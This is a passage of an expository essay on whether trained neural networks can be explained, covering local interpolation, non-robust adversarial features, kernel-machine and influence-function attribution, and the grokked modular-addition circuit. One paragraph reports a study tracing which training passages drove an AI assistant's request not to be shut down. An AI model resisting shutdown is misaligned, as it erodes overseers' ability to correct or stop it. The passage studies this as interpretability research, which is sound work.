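Coverage may well explain why FaceNet works on strangers, but it leaves out most of the computation. The layers that bring two very different photographs of a stranger close together may or may not follow steps we could describe. Hasson and colleagues warn against treating the structure of the embedding space as a property of the network, because it largely mirrors the structure of faces in the world. The network could still use that structure, wherever it came from.

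Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested direct fit with much poorer data. In an earlier experiment, chicks spent their first week with one virtual object that turned through 60 degrees, and could then recognise it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. Pandey and colleagues simulated the chicks' surroundings in a video game engine, trained networks on 10,000 images from each of the four rearing conditions, and found that the networks developed recognition skills similar to the chicks'. So blind fitting can achieve a lot with a single object, provided the learner sees it from many positions. The result is weaker evidence about new viewpoints, because the final classifier, which identified the object from each network's frozen activations, was trained on labelled images from the test phase.

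Hasson and colleagues also call networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes, because researchers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can read every weight. On this view, asking for the rules inside a trained network is like asking for the design principles of a jellyfish, and the satisfying explanation is the process that produced it. Elton calls this a "meta-level" explanation and includes the training data in it. This explains why such networks work in general, but a doctor can't use it to predict which bone the vertebra network will mark in a patient without twelfth ribs.

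### Elton's argument

Elton's case against mechanistic explanation has five steps:

1. Deep networks can fit their training data exactly, and double descent shows that they still generalise beyond the point where they do so.
2. In this regime they interpolate smoothly and locally, much as a nearest-neighbour method does.
3. A local fit does not extract the general rule behind the data.
4. A short list of rules may reproduce many of a network's outputs, but it does not describe how the network produces them.
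5. A network without the general rule cannot extrapolate outside its training distribution.

The first step has good experimental support for image classifiers, but it does not describe large language models, which mostly do not fit their main training data exactly. The second step claims that the fit is both smooth and local. Good test results support the claim that it is smooth. Elton infers that it is local from the appearance of a fitted curve, which Hasson and colleagues plotted through noisy points on a parabola. But a model can fit its data exactly without fitting it locally, as the regression model with 10,000 weak features showed.

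For the third step, the sine simulation provides evidence about only one small network. Elton extends the conclusion by doubting that networks extract features such as a cat's whiskers. But detecting whiskers differs from finding a formula for a whole curve. A network could detect whiskers in a picture and then interpolate between cats partly on that basis, in which case feature detection and interpolation would both occur, in different layers.

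Elton infers the fourth step from the second and third. If those two are right, the fourth holds for rules about the subject matter. For example, "it marks the bone below the last ribs" would misdescribe a network that compares each scan with similar scans. But "average the five most similar training examples" is also a short description of a mechanism, if we can say what makes examples similar. An explanation would therefore still be possible if networks interpolate locally, but it would have to contain different things.

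Elton presents the fifth step as a corollary of interpolation, so it depends on the second step. The small networks did fail outside their training range, but two failures on sine waves cannot prove that every network must fail on every kind of unfamiliar input.

He adds that any regularities inside a network are "solely due to the data" and not to a self-directed search for them. This is true of where the regularities come from, but it has little bearing on how the network works. A child who learns long division from worked examples also gets the procedure from those examples, and can still use it to solve new problems.

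Elton can also point to the poor record of explanation tools in 2020. Some heat maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a decision, looked nearly the same after researchers randomised many of the network's layers. In another test, researchers removed the pixels that conventional heat maps marked as important, retrained the network, and found that these pixels had mattered no more than random ones. These results are good reasons to distrust the tools, but they are not evidence that networks lack rules, since a bad tool would miss rules that were there.

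### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Elton cites an experimental result about adversarial examples as confirmation that networks do not rely on features like whiskers. Adversarial examples are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these alterations work because they change patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer.

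They define a feature more broadly than interpretability researchers do, as any function f that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

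A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In one class, each pixel is on average 0.03 higher or lower, following a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, and in the other class the pattern is reversed. Nobody could see a difference this small. But multiplying each pixel by its sign in the pattern and adding the results gives a total that averages +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the total therefore identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An equally invisible shift of 0.06 in every pixel, against the pattern, moves the total by 600 and reverses the answer.

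To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class. They relabelled each photograph with its new class, so to a person the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

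| Training photographs | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. One critic showed that when the new class is random, the small alterations could carry faint traces of visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed version controls for this. If every cat in the training set has the label "dog", a network that learns from visible features will call a normal cat a dog and score worse than guessing. The fresh network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible alterations.

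Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They suggest building human preferences into training. Results from medical imaging, Elton's own field, show how that might reduce accuracy. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-class experiment on five medical datasets, and each time the fresh network did much better than chance. On tissue images, it reached 59% where guessing gives 11%. They also trained networks to resist adversarial changes, which discourages non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on the same tissue images from 89% to 76%. When the team blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, however, the resistant network scored 46% and the ordinary one 25%. The pattern was similar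 on most of the other datasets, which supports Elton's view that networks can be accurate in ways that make them fragile. Standard models may also do worse than resistant ones without any corruption. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified photographs on which this happens, and attributes it to non-robust features that mislead the standard models.

Not every adversarial example contains a useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he trained a fresh network on photographs altered in this way, it got just 2.5% of normal photographs right. He also made a dataset of all-black and all-white images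 with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to each pixel in this task, but a deep network trained to 99.9% accuracy on the noisy labels was fooled by changes of 0.01, although it had been robust early in training. Fitting noise almost exactly was enough to make the network fragile, even though the data contained no non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to rule out such "bugs". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that don't.

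Other critics question whether non-robust features are really features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on either robust or non-robust features, using four methods, three of which use no labels. They compared the accuracy with that of networks trained on the raw images. With the least favourable method on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the accuracy and non-robust features only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. That makes them less interesting as facts about images, but classifiers trained on labels still use them, so an explanation of such a classifier has to account for them.

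Work on superposition offers a more hopeful reply. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that an invisible change to an input shifts many features slightly, and that because the features' directions overlap, these shifts add up to a large false reading of some other feature. In toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same reduction in an image classifier, but could not vary superposition there to test its effect on vulnerability. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps alone. Attacks found by a search procedure pointed in nearly the same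 direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as a sufficient cause of vulnerability but not a necessary one.

The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. If superposition is a large part of the explanation, some patterns that look like noise may be mixtures of more readable features, and separating those features would make the network easier to explain.

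Either way, non-robust features are poor evidence for local interpolation. In Elton's account, a network interpolates among many features, some peculiar to its training set. But the fresh networks did well on test photographs, so what they had learned held across the dataset. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the invisible pattern is a single rule that applies to every image, though writing it down would take 10,000 plus and minus signs and it would mean nothing to a radiologist. The experiments do count against the hope that a faithful explanation will use only concepts that people already have.

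### The failure to compress networks

Elton's other supporting argument is about the length of descriptions. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) hold that people understand a system only when they can describe it compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Centuries of instruction books have not produced a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules left out of any short set still carry a lot of information.

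Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects to resemble those that play Go. With the methods available in 2019, researchers could not readily shrink an ImageNet classifier below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could interpret the shrunken versions either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this difficulty to the world itself, which contains many facts that no principle implies. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A system that knows about balloons has to store these facts, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. Elton likewise argues that if the world is messy, networks trained on it will be messy too.

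This argument is more robust than the one from exact fit because it doesn't assume local interpolation and applies equally to language models that never fit their training data exactly. It rules out a short, complete account of everything such a network does, but not a long account with readable parts, like an encyclopaedia. Divided among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 100,000 parameters come to 100 per class, and each fact about balloons fits into a short sentence. A short explanation of one behaviour, such as how a network finds L1, is also still possible.

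The figure of 100,000 is also the best that certain methods achieved, and nobody has proved that it is the minimum. We can calculate a minimum for random labels because they contain no pattern to exploit, but nobody has done so for real photographs. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks have compact descriptions, and suggest that researchers might otherwise look for a proof that no such language exists.

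The number of units in a network is a poor guide to its complexity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions, although its designers chose the connections to produce this result. Training sometimes simplifies a network without anyone designing it to be simple. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to generalise. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the shortest possible description of the network typically gets shorter as this happens. However, researchers have mostly studied grokking on tasks with a simple underlying rule, which are closer to noughts and crosses than to Go.

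### Self-explanation and a warning light

Elton proposes that deep networks should explain their decisions in a similar way to people, and doesn't conclude that medicine should stop using them. People trust one another without being able to inspect one another's brains, partly because they can explain their decisions. A self-explaining system would give a decision and an explanation, with an uncertainty estimate for each, and warn the user when an input lies outside its training range.

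His example is a network that judges whether a lung nodule is cancerous and also scores visual attributes such as its texture and roundness. Developers of such networks had presented the scores as explanations of the diagnosis, because both outputs branch off from the same layers. Elton objects that the diagnosis might not depend on the attributes at all. He suggests measuring the connection with mutual information (MI), which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For an attribute A, a diagnosis D and the units Lᵢ of the last shared layer, the score is

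R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) · MI(Lᵢ, A)

The score is high when the units informative about the diagnosis are also informative about the attribute. A second check is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the main network, the network must also be using something else.

The score can show that an explanation is unrelated to the decision, but it can't confirm a good one. If large nodules tend to be both cancerous and irregular in shape, a unit that responds only to size will share information with both the diagnosis and the shape score, even if shape plays no part in the diagnosis. To test whether shape affects the diagnosis, someone would have to change what the network represents about shape and see whether the diagnosis changed.

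Elton suggests basing the warning light on whether a new input falls within the convex hull of the training inputs, after reducing the number of dimensions. This check would catch a scan of the wrong body part, but it could miss cases where the mechanism matters most. Rudimentary or missing twelfth ribs are common enough that some 20 of the vertebra network's 249 training scans probably came from patients with them. The light might well stay off for the next such patient, even though the bone the network marks could depend on whether it uses the ribs or the kidneys.

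## The view that a network is best explained by its training examples

On one view, the best explanation of a network's output is a list of training examples, each weighted by how much it contributed to that output. A doctor who doubts where the vertebra network has put its mark, for example, could ask which training scans led it there. Hasson and colleagues also explain networks by their data, but only in general terms. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem that divides a single prediction into contributions from the training examples.

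### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x, the query, with the training examples:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, the coefficient aᵢ sets how much example i counts, and b is a constant offset. Domingos derives the formula from the way gradient descent sets the weights, even though the network itself stores no training examples and makes no explicit comparisons.

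If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights w follow a smooth path through training time t:

dw/dt = −∇L

Here ∇L lists how the total loss changes with each weight. As the weights move, the network's output on the query moves too, even though the query plays no part in training. By the chain rule,

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L

where ∇f(x) lists how the output on x changes with each weight. The total loss is a sum over the training examples. Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output there; if the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is the output minus the label. Applying the chain rule again gives ∇L = Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), and therefore

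df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is large and positive when a small change in the weights that raises the output on xᵢ also raises the output on x. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos then defines the path kernel, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel summed over the whole run. Multiplying and dividing each term by it produces the theorem:

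f_T(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ), where b = f₀(x) and aᵢ = −∫ eᵢ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt

A network's prediction is the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. At every moment during training, each example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error. This changes the prediction for a new input to the extent that the network's outputs for the two inputs depend on the weights in the same way.

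The two-weight linear model trained from zero on the single input (1, 2), with label 5, is a simple example. Its tangent kernel is the dot product of any two inputs and doesn't change during training. The remaining error, summed over the run, is 1, so the formula predicts the dot product of the query with (1, 2), which is also the output of the trained weights.

Domingos thinks the theorem makes weights much easier to interpret. The final weights are the initial ones plus a weighted sum of the training examples, each represented by its gradient ∇f(xᵢ), so running the network amounts to matching the query against all the examples at once. People already try to explain outputs by looking for training examples that resemble the query, and the path kernel gives a measure of resemblance based on how the network was trained. This measure can differ from closeness in the input space. Domingos points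 out that all the peaks of a sine wave are close together in gradient space, however far apart they are as inputs, so his view doesn't require local interpolation in the ordinary sense.

More contentiously, he also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations at all, since the features in the formula are gradients of a function that the designers fixed in advance. In his account, gradient descent only selects from features already available.

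### How far the comparison with kernel machines goes

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients and the offset are the same for every query x. In Domingos's formula both depend on x, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. The offset is the untrained network's output on x, and each coefficient is an average of a training example's error over the course of training, with weights that depend on x.

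Letting the coefficients vary with the query is a serious weakness, because any function then fits the formula. For any positive kernel K and m training examples, setting aᵢ = (f(x) − b) / (m K(x, xᵢ)) makes the formula equal f(x), even if f was never fitted to the data. The last step of the proof can also fail, because the tangent kernel can be positive at some times and negative at others, and if its integral is zero, the coefficient is undefined.

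The line before that step has neither problem. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) recommend stopping there, and note that the output's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. A trained network is then the sum of a long series of kernel machines, each with a different kernel.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make the coefficients constant for classifiers. It treats the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's outputs, so the derivative of the usual classification loss stays the same throughout training. It also sets the last layer's initial weights to zero, which gives every query the same offset. The formula holds exactly for steps of finite size, although the kernel has to treat a training example differently from a query at the same point.

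Domingos's proof assumes infinitely small steps and plain gradient descent, but developers use larger steps, random batches of examples and more elaborate methods such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the sum over examples to these methods. The extended formula describes the average output over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. The proofs require smooth activation functions, so they don't fully cover ReLU networks. These extensions make the formula fairly secure, but they don't settle how much of a network's behaviour it explains.

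### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that learn

The answer depends largely on how much the kernel changes during training. Consider a model with two inputs, p and q, and four weights:

f = (a² − b²)p + (c² − d²)q

The network's tangent kernel for the inputs (p, q) and (p′, q′) is 4(a² + b²)pp′ + 4(c² + d²)qq′. Suppose all four weights start at the same value, which makes the output zero, and the data follow the rule y = p, so q is irrelevant. Gradient descent with tiny steps leaves the products ab and cd unchanged, which is enough to calculate the final weights.

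| Starting value of each weight | Kernel before training | Kernel after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800pp′ + 800qq′ | 800.01pp′ + 800qq′ |
| 0.1 | 0.08pp′ + 0.08qq′ | 4.00pp′ + 0.08qq′ |

Both models end up computing y = p exactly. With large starting weights, the model can fit the data with tiny adjustments that hardly change the kernel, a regime researchers call lazy training. With small starting weights, the model has to change a lot, and its kernel comes to reflect which input matters. By the end, p counts fifty times as much as q when the kernel compares two inputs.

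Extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights also train lazily, and their nearly constant kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. When the kernel is constant, it cancels out of the formula for aᵢ and the coefficients no longer depend on the query, so Domingos's comparison works best for networks that learn no new features. Networks in practical use do learn new features, and according to Guo and colleagues, the best of them clearly outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts.

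Guo and colleagues also observed kernels changing during training. They trained a classifier to tell points on a circle from points inside it, and found the 100 training points most similar, under the kernel, to each of several chosen points. Before training, these neighbours came from both classes, but by the end most shared the chosen point's class. On small samples of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, similarity within each class rose during training while similarity between classes fell towards zero.

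This undermines Domingos's claim about representations. The designers fix the function in advance, but its gradients depend on the current weights, which change during training. Courtois and colleagues show that if a network's last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the list of activations feeding into it. The tangent kernel for two inputs therefore includes the dot product of those activations. If the vertebra network represents "this bone has ribs" in its last middle layer, sharing that feature makes two scans count as more similar. So the claim that the network compares a scan with its training scans is compatible with the claim that it detects ribs.

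The theorem also doesn't distinguish networks that have found a general method from those that haven't. Courtois and colleagues gave networks the outline of a shape and trained them to fill it in. A simple procedure solves this by going along each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary point. A standard image network filled in nearly all the test shapes almost perfectly but failed on a much more intricate one, which they take as support for Domingos. For a one-dimensional version of the task, however, they built an architecture that could carry out the procedure, and with enough channels per layer it learned to do so. After training on rows with ten boundary points, its error on rows with twenty was about one in ten million. Training failed when the filter in one layer was slightly larger. The sum over examples applies in much the same way to the successes and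 the failures, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Influence functions

Calculating a path kernel requires the weights from every stage of training, which is expensive for a large network. Influence functions need only the final weights. They estimate how an answer would change if one training example were missing or counted for more. For removing example z from a training set of N examples, the classical estimate is

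change in f(x) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ℓ(z) is the loss on z and H, the Hessian, records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Weights move further in directions where the loss is flatter. Suppose a model predicts the average of 100 readings, which is 5, and one reading is 15. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the formula predicts a change of −0.1 if that reading is removed. The true change is −0.101.

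The formula is closely linked to Domingos's result, because without H⁻¹ it is the tangent kernel at the end of training multiplied by the example's remaining error. This is a problem in networks that fit their data exactly, where the remaining error is zero. The model trained on (1, 2) fits its only example exactly, so the estimated influence of that example is zero. Yet removing it and retraining from zero weights would reduce the prediction on (1, 2) from 5 to 0. H also has no inverse in this case, because the loss is completely flat in one direction.

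Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore estimate only how the final weights would shift if an example counted slightly more, with penalties for moving far from those weights or from the outputs they produce. An efficient approximation of the curvature, called EK-FAC, let them do this for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

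One test looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's request not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the request but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew and a story about a man close to death in a desert. In larger models, passages in one language also had more influence on responses in another. The abstraction had limits, though, since a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

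*Tracing model outputs to the training data*, the AI company Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, but that any single passage contributes much less than the information in a typical sentence. Typical answers therefore did not seem to be recitations of particular passages. However, Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text, and they probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones they found.

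### How well the estimates find the right data

Researchers can test whether data is influential by removing it and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted falsehoods, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject made the retrained model repeat the falsehoods less often, and influence-type methods chose better examples than simpler baselines did. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

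Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates in small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the text and others without the sentences that contained the grammatical pattern or facts under test. For each query that only a model trained on all the text got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences estimated to be most influential came from the removed set. For queries like "There are few cars", up to 86% of those training sentences did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, although a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time.

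The methods did worse on facts. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and for a model trained on Wikipedia the figure was at most 26%. With one widely used method, about two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part, such as Paris but not France. Results for larger models are not obviously better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time.

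These results could mean that the estimates are poor, or that the networks learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, could separate the two explanations because they fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and so knew which documents had taught each one. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, while EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Poor estimates are therefore at least part of the explanation.

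Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. The evidence in a document usually sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its weight. The perfectly fitted example has the same problem (1, 2). Removing the 1 − p factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised one simple method's recall from 1% to 100% in one set-up. On a separate benchmark of real facts, removing the factor alone improved the results of retraining by up to 4.9 times.

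Networks also learn from indirect evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues retrained 270 small language models after removing different groups of sentences. Removing influential sentences that did not contain a grammatical pattern hurt performance on that pattern more than removing the same number of random sentences. They also warn that influence scores can miss redundancy. If a model can learn the same thing from two hundred sentences, removing any one may have no effect, though removing them all would. Each sentence's low score is then correct but misleading about the influence of the group.

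Much more accurate estimates are possible with more computation. *MAGIC* (2025) works back through the entire training run to calculate the exact effect of a slight change in an example's weight, and it almost perfectly predicts the results of changing the training data. The computation required grows with the number of answers to be explained, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes approximations that need less of it for studying many answers at once. The weak results for large language models are therefore probably due more to the computation that good estimates require than to the lack of a right answer.

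### What a list of examples explains

For some purposes, a reliable list of examples is what a user needs. If a chatbot says caciocavallo is Canadian, someone can use the list to find and correct the faulty documents. The list can also help distinguish recitation from something more general, as with the passages about survival. Similarly, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues used influence analysis to trace language models' reasoning to procedural knowledge in their training text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of these methods, since the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

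The list of training examples does not explain why the network treats them as relevant. The similarity score comes from two gradients with one entry per weight, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it summarises 52 billion products. A reader can guess what the examples have in common, but that guess is a new hypothesis about the mechanism and must be tested separately.

Suppose the vertebra network marks a bone in a patient without twelfth ribs, and a perfect attribution method identifies ten influential training scans. If several show patients with the same condition, the doctor learns that the network was trained on relevant cases. But every scan of that region shows both the kidneys and the lowest ribs, so the same ten scans could be influential whether the network uses the kidneys or the ribs. Only an intervention on the image or the network could show which it uses. Removing scans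 from the training set would instead show what another network would have learned without them.

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training, because these functions describe small changes around the final weights. They also found that influence could be divided among a network's layers, and that the middle layers carried the more abstract patterns. Anthropic hopes to use this division to connect influential examples with the neurons and circuits responsible for an answer.

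## The view that generalising networks contain algorithms that can be recovered

A view that guides much of mechanistic interpretability is that when a network generalises, it is often because it has learned a procedure, which people can recover with enough work. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, in which researchers have followed a circuit as it formed during training and written down the algorithm it carries out. These networks do not work by local interpolation, even though they fit their training data exactly and predict new data well, which Elton takes to be the mark of local interpolation.

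### Generalising long after the fit

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in gaps in tables. Each table gave the results of one operation on pairs of numbers, such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 modulo 7 is 2. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90.

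In the best-known run, the network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, and trained on half of the division table, about 4,700 equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

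The length of the delay depends on the set-up. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on arithmetic. The delay is useful for interpretability because the same network fits its training data equally well before and after it generalises, so researchers can look for what has changed inside it.

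Delayed generalisation alone is not evidence of an algorithm, though. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it even in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). The two-weight model trained on the single input (1, 2), with label 5, can show how this might happen. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂ and the weights start at (5, 0), which fit the training example but predict 10 instead of 0 for the input (2, −1). Weight decay shrinks both weights by 0.1% per step. Gradient descent keeps the output on the training example very close to 5, while the part of the weights that this example does not constrain slowly decays. The prediction for (2, −1) falls to 3.7 after 1,000 steps and to 0.07 after 5,000. The test error gets close to zero long after the model first fits the training example, but the model computes a weighted sum of its inputs throughout.

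### Addition on a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a circle is for. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side) and 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They used strong weight decay, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes through the training set, and tested it on the rest. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but took around 10,000 passes to get close to 100% on the others.

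The algorithm they found treats addition as rotation. It has three steps, which use an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The network converts each input into a position on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the neurons multiply these values together to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

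   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The score is highest when c equals a + b, ignoring whole turns of the circle, and the network outputs the number with the highest score.

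Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with a single frequency, k = 1. Each number then sits a seventh of a turn further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43), with the cosine first. The second step gives

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

This is also the position of 2, because nine steps round a circle of seven places end two places past the start. The score for answer c is cos(2π(9 − c)/7):

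| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The network never has to check whether the sum has passed 7, since the circle takes care of the wrapping.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and the two best wrong answers score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. Each frequency arranges the numbers round the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

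### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations, which suggested the algorithm but did not prove that the network used it. They then tested this by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of a network and measuring the effect on its performance. Before ablation, the network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss after the change |
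|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the scores that belong to the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. The first row is especially informative about mechanism because the team replaced most of the neurons with short formulas that contain no training examples, and the network worked almost exactly as before.

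In two of the rows, the simplified network did better than the original. This suggests that the parts outside the algorithm contributed mostly small errors. The algorithm is therefore not a complete description of the network, since a complete one would reproduce those errors. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula closely enough for the team to replace them. Still, few explanations of a trained network have passed such demanding tests. The results were broadly similar when the team changed the number of layers, the modulus and the share of pairs used for training, although other architectures can learn a different method for the same sums.

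### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

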